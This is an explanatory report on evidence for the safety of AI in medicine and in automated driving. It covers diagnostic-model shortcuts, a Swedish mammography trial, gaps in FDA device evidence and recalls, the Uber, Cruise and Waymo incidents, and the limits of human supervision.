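Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink caused errors in a skin-cancer model approved in Europe. The ink raised the model's cancer scores for harmless moles and caused more false alarms, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019).

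In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler shortcuts by using an image generator to add one abnormality, such as a lung mass, to real chest X-rays that had shown no disease. Radiologists judged 93 per cent of a sample of the edited images realistic. The team then ran four existing X-ray models on the original and edited versions.

The models correctly raised their scores for the abnormality that the team had added, but they also raised their scores for others. When the team added a lung mass, even the least affected model's scores for the other conditions rose by 20 to 58 percentile points. The model had apparently learned that people with one abnormality often have several. That is true on average, but it can't show whether a particular patient with a lung mass also has a hernia. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the image generator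 often enlarged the heart when the team hadn't requested it, and in those images a higher score for an enlarged heart was correct.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on both real and edited images. This largely removed the shortcut and improved accuracy for five of six conditions in X-rays from other institutions. But each edited image had gained only one abnormality, and training on these images introduced a smaller shortcut in the opposite direction, with the new model tending to underrate a condition when another was present.

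### Who does the average leave out?

Dutta and colleagues broke down the sepsis model's results by race and sex, using the definition of sepsis they had trained it on. The AUC was 92 per cent for Black patients, 91 per cent for Asian patients and 88 per cent for white patients. It was 90 per cent for women and 88 per cent for men. Wong and colleagues also found no major gaps by age, sex, race or ethnicity, apart from those that reflected how common sepsis was in each group.

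The larger gap was between patients with different levels of urgency. The AUC was 95 per cent for emergency patients whom triage staff rated less urgent, but 74 per cent for those who needed immediate attention. Sepsis affected 18 per cent of the immediate group and 0.1 per cent of the less urgent one. The overall AUC of 89 per cent is high partly because two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 75 per cent.

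A model can have similar AUCs across groups and still miss a larger share of sepsis cases in one of them. Hospitals normally use one alert threshold for everybody, so if one group's scores tend to be lower, more of that group's sepsis cases will fall below the threshold, even if the model ranks patients within each group equally well. An audit should compare sensitivity and false alarms across groups at the threshold the hospital uses.

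Many studies are too small to find such gaps. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on IDx-DR's sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 people in their analysis were Asian. At the trial's average rate, about three of them would have had the disease, which is too few to show much about the software's accuracy for Asian patients.

### Does better detection help patients?

A tool can be accurate in every group and still make no difference, for example if doctors would have found the same cases without it. A randomised trial can directly test whether it makes a difference. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest such trials of diagnostic AI, in which 105,934 Swedish women had breast screening with or without AI.

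In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the software highlighted suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. These include tumours that the screening missed and fast-growing ones that appeared afterwards.

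| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent decrease to an 18 per cent increase, so the trial did not show a reduction. It was designed only to test whether screening with AI was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure, and the result was narrowly within that limit. This result still matters because the software also reduced radiologists' workload.

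To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 12 per cent reduction, researchers would need a far larger trial, with nearly 600,000 women in each group. Developers of driverless cars face the same difficulty in showing a reduction in deaths.

The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with similar numbers of tumours, so many of the 80 or so extra cancers must have been ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. Earlier detection could save a life if the tumour is dangerous, but it leads to needless treatment if the tumour would never have caused symptoms. The detection rate was also higher for invasive cancers, which is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show how many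 women benefited.

The trial tested a combination of software and radiologists in Sweden. It doesn't show how the software would perform alone, or in a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

### How many devices have this kind of evidence?

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5 per cent, to registered trials. Twelve had results in a peer-reviewed journal, and three had trials whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or disability. Only nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup.

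These figures are probably too low, because the researchers found trials through links in FDA's summaries and would have missed a good trial that a company ran after clearance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* used a broader measure, the studies that the summaries describe. Of 691 devices cleared by 2023, 53 had prospective data and six had data from a randomised trial. Only 31 summaries gave demographic details.

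The studies also tended to be small. Among devices that reported a sample size, the median was 300 patients. If 30 of those patients were ill and the software found 27, its measured sensitivity would be 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 73 to 98 per cent.

Not every device needs a randomised trial. Software that measures bone length, for example, only has to measure accurately. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on representative records before clearance, prospective studies around the time of clearance and outcome trials afterwards, according to epocrates. One obstacle is that trials can take years. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, by which time a manufacturer could have replaced the software several times.

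## What has gone wrong on the road?

In the best-documented failures of automated cars, the sensors usually detected the danger. The software then misidentified it, lost track of it or chose a response that made things worse. Some of these failures killed or injured people. Others caused no collision, so they are not counted in the crash rates that companies publish.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

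On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go.

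| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane, or none |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
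| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its classification and its past positions, but it discarded the past positions whenever the classification changed. A few consecutive positions would have shown that the woman was moving across the road. But her classification kept changing, so the software kept starting again without them. It also assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were.

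Uber's software could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case. Its design didn't account for jaywalkers, although Uber knew that people cross in such places. Uber trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests.

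The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed (a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s² each second). Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator a chance to take over, but the software didn't alert her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

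The delay probably mattered less than the changing classifications. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking without the delay, within Uber's limits, would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and could have stopped in about 140 feet within the same limits.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, which removed a safeguard that didn't depend on the experimental software. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, but it also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber's driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads.

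Uber stopped road testing after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph. The revised software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian would jaywalk. It also braked without the earlier delay, even when braking could only lessen an impact, and the Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

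In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. That supports the diagnosis, but it is weak evidence that the software would avoid other crashes, because the engineers already knew which situation it had to handle.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong response to a collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

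The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light changed, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi predicted that she would leave its lane in time, and it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in that lane. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, knocking her into the robotaxi's path, and fled.

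A camera on the robotaxi captured that first collision, but the software lost track of the woman less than a second later and recognised her only intermittently after that. It finally braked in response to an unidentified object in the road. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman points out that Exponent also found the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking then did not require predicting the first collision, between her and a Nissan. Nearly five seconds before impact, the robotaxi's own forecasts for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision,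 but its software didn't consider collisions between other road users.

#### The pull-over

Cruise's software chose what to do after a collision partly based on where on the car the impact occurred. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the regulator NHTSA, explains that the software misclassified this collision as a side impact and made the car pull over instead of staying put. The woman was so close that the car's body largely hid her from its lidar sensors.

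The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, while a side camera showed her feet and lower legs. The software stopped the car because a wheel was slipping against her body, and it treated the slip as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

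Engineers call a stable stopped position a "minimal risk condition", and reaching it often requires a driverless car to move out of traffic. Cruise's design relied on the software to determine correctly when that move was safe. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the dragging resulted from a functional insufficiency.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that its update would have kept the car still in this crash. Koopman suggests a broader rule, that after a collision the car should wait briefly for remote staff to check the scene, even if it blocks the road. This would cause some congestion, but it wouldn't rely on the software to interpret the collision correctly.

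#### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's response was slow and disorganised. The remote contractors could see and hear the crash almost immediately, but Cruise first classified it as minor. Its crisis team did not clearly establish that the car had dragged the woman until early the next morning. By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging.

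Cruise gave federal officials a less complete account than it gave San Francisco officials, who saw the full video and discussed the dragging with the company. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a video call with NHTSA in which Cruise staff didn't mention the dragging and technical problems stopped the relevant part of the video from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the video that day. The company's written report omitted the dragging, although NHTSA had specifically required details of what happened after the crash. A second report, ten days after the crash, didn't correct the omission.

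California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It also paid $112,500 to settle with the state's Public Utilities Commission, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports.

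Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The report's admissions against Cruise's interest are therefore more convincing than its judgements about what was unforeseeable.

### Waymo, 2026: roads with temporary rules

Several of Waymo's problems in 2026 involved temporary changes to the normal rules of the road. In April, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

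In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition can fix only the first problem, because a car might identify a row of cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid something its software ranks as more dangerous.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and decided on 8 June to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles. The updated software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed cars that might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

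The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that in one incident, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

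California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's concern about "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". The ban covers both driverless testing and commercial service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries and that it was working with officials to resume service. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

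On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. According to Rivers, each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no final remedy yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and says that none caused a collision or injury. The fleet encountered these circumstances 11 times in 40 days, though they may well be unusual for any one car.

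The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo says a car followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer, and the car was involved in a collision. A human driver would normally assume that an order to stop still applied when a passing truck hid the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

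An earlier recall shows the difference between detecting a danger and responding to it properly. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, keeping cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

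#### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations. Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes can't show whether this collision was avoidable.

Investigators will need to establish when the car detected the child, how quickly it braked, and whether it should already have been going more slowly. A car can react faster than any person and still hit a child because it approached the school too fast.

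### Which failures would crash rates reveal?

Crash rates would have given little warning of most of these failures.

| Incident | Type of failure | Effect on the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Perception and prediction | None until the woman died |
| Cruise's pull-over | Wrong inference, and behaviour after a collision | None, because the crash already counted |
| Cruise's reports to NHTSA | Organisational | None |
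| Waymo in closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Unusual road rules | None, because nobody reported a collision |
| Waymo and the traffic officer | Unusual road rules | One collision |
| Waymo in Santa Monica | Not yet established | One collision with a pedestrian |

The dragging in San Francisco made the woman's injuries much worse, but it would not change a count of injury crashes. A breakdown by severity might show the difference, but only after someone had suffered the worse injuries.

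The closed-lane incidents are missing from Waymo's comparison with human drivers for a further reason, which is that the comparison leaves out freeways. Nor do 11 incidents without a collision show that entering a closed lane is safe. If each had a 24 per cent chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none:

(1 − 0.24)¹¹ ≈ 0.05

Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the incidents as independent, and several cars sometimes entered the same closure.

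A design review could have caught more, because several of the failures began as precautions. Uber delayed braking to prevent false alarms, and Cruise's cars pulled over after some collisions to get out of traffic. Waymo's cars entered construction zones partly because their software was avoiding other hazards. These aims were reasonable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that unexpected braking can cause a following driver to hit the car from behind, and the agency opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise's cars in 2022. But each precaution needed its own hazard analysis, including what would happen if the software had misunderstood the situation.

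### What US crash reporting leaves out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies that operate automated cars in the United States to report crashes. At the time of the Cruise crash, a company had to report a serious crash within a day and send an update after ten days. NHTSA looks for patterns in the reports and uses them to open investigations.

Crash reports don't capture dangerous driving that ends without a crash. When NHTSA began investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it had two crash reports. It found two more cases through public reports, in which cars had encroached on people in crosswalks. When it investigated Waymo's cars for passing stopped school buses, NHTSA asked the company for every allegation it knew of, whether or not there was a crash. Such a request can uncover a problem before anyone is hurt, but the regulator first has to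 know which behaviour to ask about.

The system also depends on the company's own description of events. NHTSA had the video of the Cruise crash within a day, so it could compare the written report with what had happened. Without a video or a witness, an omission like Cruise's would be much harder to notice.

Recall filings fill some of the gaps because they can describe incidents without collisions, as Waymo's construction-zone filing does. But manufacturers write the filings and may explain little in them. The form has a separate field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in its filings on construction zones and flooded roads, and Cruise marked it "not reported" in its filing on the pull-over.

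These gaps also make it hard to compare companies. A long list of recalls may mean that a company's cars fail often, that it runs a lot of them, or that it reports problems quickly. Waymo's list therefore can't show whether its cars are safer than Tesla's or Zoox's. The American system also doesn't cover Chinese operators' cars in China.

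## What has gone wrong in clinics?

Manufacturers have recalled roughly one in twenty of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised, often within the first year or two. The FDA has also received reports of injuries, but these rarely establish whether the AI caused them, and a missed diagnosis may never lead to a report. In some of the best-described cases, staff assumed that software had checked a scan when it hadn't, or the software rejected photographs that nurses took in ordinary clinics. These were bigger problems than the model's accuracy.

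### Recalls and missing evidence

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, although a fault that affected several products counts more than once. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. Seventy-nine of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices that take the 510(k) route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

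A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. Of the 903 devices it examined, 43 had been recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

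The raw difference is threefold, but it shrinks when Ren and colleagues adjust for other device features. They estimate that a typical radiology device has a 3.7 per cent chance of recall within a year if it has a clinical study and 4.9 per cent if it doesn't, though the uncertainty around both figures is much larger than the gap. Where information was missing, the estimated risk was 39 per cent higher than with a study, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 16 per cent lower to three and a half times as high. The researchers still count this as an association because they required only an 80 per cent probability that the risk was higher.

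Hardware made more difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combine software with equipment, but only 2.1 per cent of stand-alone software. Some of those recalls may have been unrelated to AI. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware, which may partly explain their stronger result.

Recalls also depend on who is looking for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but had 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies may also sell more devices and employ more people to investigate complaints. The study would also have missed faults that any company corrected through an ordinary software update without labelling it a recall.

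### What injury reports leave out

Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctions in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 857 were for malfunctions, 84 for injuries and two for deaths. Both deaths involved users of a blood-glucose meter, and neither report indicates that the meter contributed.

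That meter and a machine for identifying microbes account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues attribute more than 98 per cent of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four most-reported product types in their table account for only 82 per cent. As with vehicle recalls, a long list of reports doesn't by itself show that a product is dangerous. Most products have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* lists adverse events for only 36 of 691 devices.

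A missed diagnosis is especially unlikely to produce a report. Someone has to find the disease later, go back to the earlier scan, notice that the software cleared it and decide that the software should have flagged it. If a doctor also missed the disease, the hospital may investigate only the doctor.

The report form is also better suited to broken equipment than to poor predictions. Suppose software gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That alone isn't evidence of a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, but no single patient's report would show it. Babic and colleagues point out that the form has no category for this, or for accuracy that declines over time or is worse in one group of patients. For example,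 it took a large external validation to show how many cases the original Epic Sepsis Model missed.

None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, and about a third have no date. Device codes don't identify AI products, so researchers have to find many of the relevant reports by hand, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. A Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counts at least 1,401 reports since 2021 on devices that use AI. At least 115 of those reports mention problems with software, algorithms or programming.

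Some reports attribute human mistakes to a device. In 2019 a patient got a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis and later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. The case went into the database as an injury, but HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues therefore consider the classification inaccurate. If the company's service relies on analysts, though, its safety case has to cover their mistakes too.

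### A child's scan in a queue for adults

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, describes a general hospital that used AI to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool's authorisation didn't cover children, but their scans went onto the same list. The radiographer who scanned a child with a brain bleed noticed the abnormality but didn't alert anyone, assuming the software would. It didn't, and the radiologist found the bleed several hours later.

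The College calls this case both a "hypothetical illustration" and an "anonymised clinical example", so it is weak evidence that these exact events happened. But American radiologists describe a similar mistake in *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* (Sammer, 2022), which mentions at least a couple of instances in which staff took the absence of a flag to mean that the software had found nothing, when it had never analysed the child's scan.

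A more accurate model wouldn't have helped those children. Some adult models work fairly well on older children. *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that an adult bleed detector had 94.2 per cent sensitivity and 94.7 per cent specificity on 1,996 head scans from children aged six and over. If a hospital runs such a detector only on adults, it may push children with the same condition further down the queue.

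Other models trained on adults do fail on children, particularly young ones. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes a test of models that detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Among healthy children under 11, the models raised more false alarms the younger the child was, whichever set of adult images they were trained on. Hospitals can't easily tell which tools are suitable for children, since only four of 213 radiology devices have clear labels for use in children, according to *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*.

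The hospital in the College's example kept the tool for adults and changed its system so that every child's head scan went to the top of the list. The change is a stronger control than a reminder to staff because it works even if they forget that the tool is only for adults.

### Retinal photographs in Thailand

Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease was supposed to relieve a shortage of retinal specialists in Thailand, which had about 200 for 4.5 million patients, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the software. It rejected photographs below a certain quality, but the nurses had limited resources and couldn't always take better ones. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to go elsewhere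 for an examination.

Rejecting a poor photograph is sensible, since a guess could send home someone who is losing their sight. But people who get no result may go undiagnosed, a risk that accuracy figures don't cover. Suppose a clinic screens 100 people who have the disease, and the software rejects the photographs of 20 of them. With 90 per cent sensitivity, it misses eight of the other 80. If half of the 20 without a result never go to their follow-up appointment, another ten go undiagnosed. The real number could be higher, because in the German study of IDx-DR, staff had the most trouble photographing patients with severe disease.

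A later study in Thailand's national screening programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that such software could perform about as well as retina specialists. The software's all-clears were correct 95.5 per cent of the time, and the specialists' 92.4 per cent. This is consistent with the nurses' experience, because software can read good photographs well and still be hard to use in a clinic that struggles to take them.

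### A language model's advice in Kenya

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a review that found only 19 prospective randomised trials with real patient data among 4,609 clinical studies of large language models.

They also summarise two studies of a language model that advised clinicians in Kenyan primary care. In the first, reviewers examined 1,469 past consultations at 16 clinics and judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8 per cent). The harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of these, so clinicians had filtered it out in fewer than half. The reviewers also found 118 consultations in which an existing risk had disappeared entirely. One dangerous dose can outweigh many small improvements, so the similar totals don't show that harms and benefits cancelled out.

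The second study, a randomised trial with 9,691 patients, found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious harm to the model. This is reassuring about common harms but much less so about rare ones. If half of the patients were in the AI group, finding no serious harm would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600 patients. Fourteen days is also too short to reveal most missed cancers.

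### Sinus surgery: allegations without a finding

Some of the most serious allegations concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. In the three years before that, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Tuoi Tre News. The agency has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured by November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

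Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and both allege in lawsuits that the AI contributed. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations, so the cases are not independent evidence about the device. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the device, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and both lawsuits were still in progress in February 2026.

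The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but without the number of operations in each period, nobody can tell whether problems became more frequent or surgeons used the device more. Investigators would also need records of where the system showed each instrument and where it really was, and would need to check whether the older software would have made the same mistake.

Judging whether a device missed something can depend on its manufacturer's account. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the other incidents on how data appeared on screen, but declined to explain every case fully.

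### Causes and controls

Sorting failures by cause helps identify the right control, although one case can have several causes. The examples of an integration fault and of unsafe use come from reports that Babic and colleagues describe.

| Type of failure | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Harmful advice in Kenyan consultations | Tests on local cases, and separate checks on drug doses |
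| Wrong patient group | An adult triage tool in a hospital that also scans children | A separate queue for children |
| Poor input | Rejected photographs in Thai clinics | Better equipment, and an examination on the same day |
| Integration fault | Emergency alerts from a patient-monitoring platform that didn't reach the right staff | Tests of the whole alert system, and a second alert if nobody responds |
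| Unsafe use | A wrong glucose reading from an expired cartridge of test strips | A meter that won't accept expired strips |

A better model might give less harmful advice and cope with poorer photographs, but it wouldn't deliver a lost alert.

Vehicle crash reporting has gaps too, but a collision is hard to overlook, and the car usually records what happened. Investigators reconstructed the Uber crash in Tempe to a tenth of a second. Waymo also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. Clinical reporting is broader in one respect, because the FDA requires reports of dangerous malfunctions even when no patient is harmed, while American crash reports leave out near misses. But clinical reporting has no equivalent of mileage. Hospitals could provide one by recording how many scans each tool analyses. They could also look for missed diagnoses by taking a sample of scans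 in which the tool found nothing wrong and checking what doctors later found.

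## Can a human supervisor be counted as a safeguard?

A human supervisor counts as a safeguard only to the extent that they catch the software's mistakes. Drivers stop watching the road when the car usually steers well, and doctors accept wrong answers from software that is usually right, yet many safety cases assume that supervisors catch nearly all mistakes. Supervision works for some tasks, but developers have to measure how well it works for each one.

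### The arithmetic of supervision

Suppose the software errs with probability p, and the person misses a fraction m of those errors. The rate of errors that get past both is:

residual error rate = p × m

Suppose diagnostic software misses 4 per cent of fractures on X-rays, and a doctor who checks every image misses 10 per cent of the software's errors. The residual rate is 0.04 × 0.1, or four in every 1,000 fractures. The manufacturer then improves the software so that it misses only 1 per cent. If the doctor still missed 10 per cent of its errors, one fracture in 1,000 would get through. But the doctor now sees a quarter as many errors and may check less carefully. If the doctor's miss rate rises to 50 per cent, the residual rate is 0.01 × 0.5, or five in 1,000, which is worse than before the improvement.

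This tendency to accept a machine's output when one should overrule it is called automation bias. Research cited in the NTSB's Uber report found that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so m can't be treated as a constant.

A developer also cannot estimate m from how well people perform without the software. A doctor who misses 10 per cent of all fractures may miss half of the faint ones that the software misses. The easiest controllability rating in ISO 26262 in effect assumes that m is at most 1 per cent.

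People also overrule software that was right. If they do so for a fraction w of its correct outputs, the total error rate is:

p × m + (1 − p) × w

With p at 1 per cent, m at 50 per cent and w at 1 per cent, the total is about 1.5 per cent, which is worse than the software alone.

### Drivers who stop watching

The operator of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe was trained and paid to watch the road, and had completed the test route 73 times in automated mode. According to the NTSB, her phone streamed a television show throughout the fatal trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Before the crash she looked down for about five seconds, then looked up one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding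 in time.

Uber had cameras that filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. After the crash, it brought back the second person and installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

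Private owners have less training and no supervisor. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver must watch constantly and stays responsible. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises the agency's review of 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 of them for reasons such as too little data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

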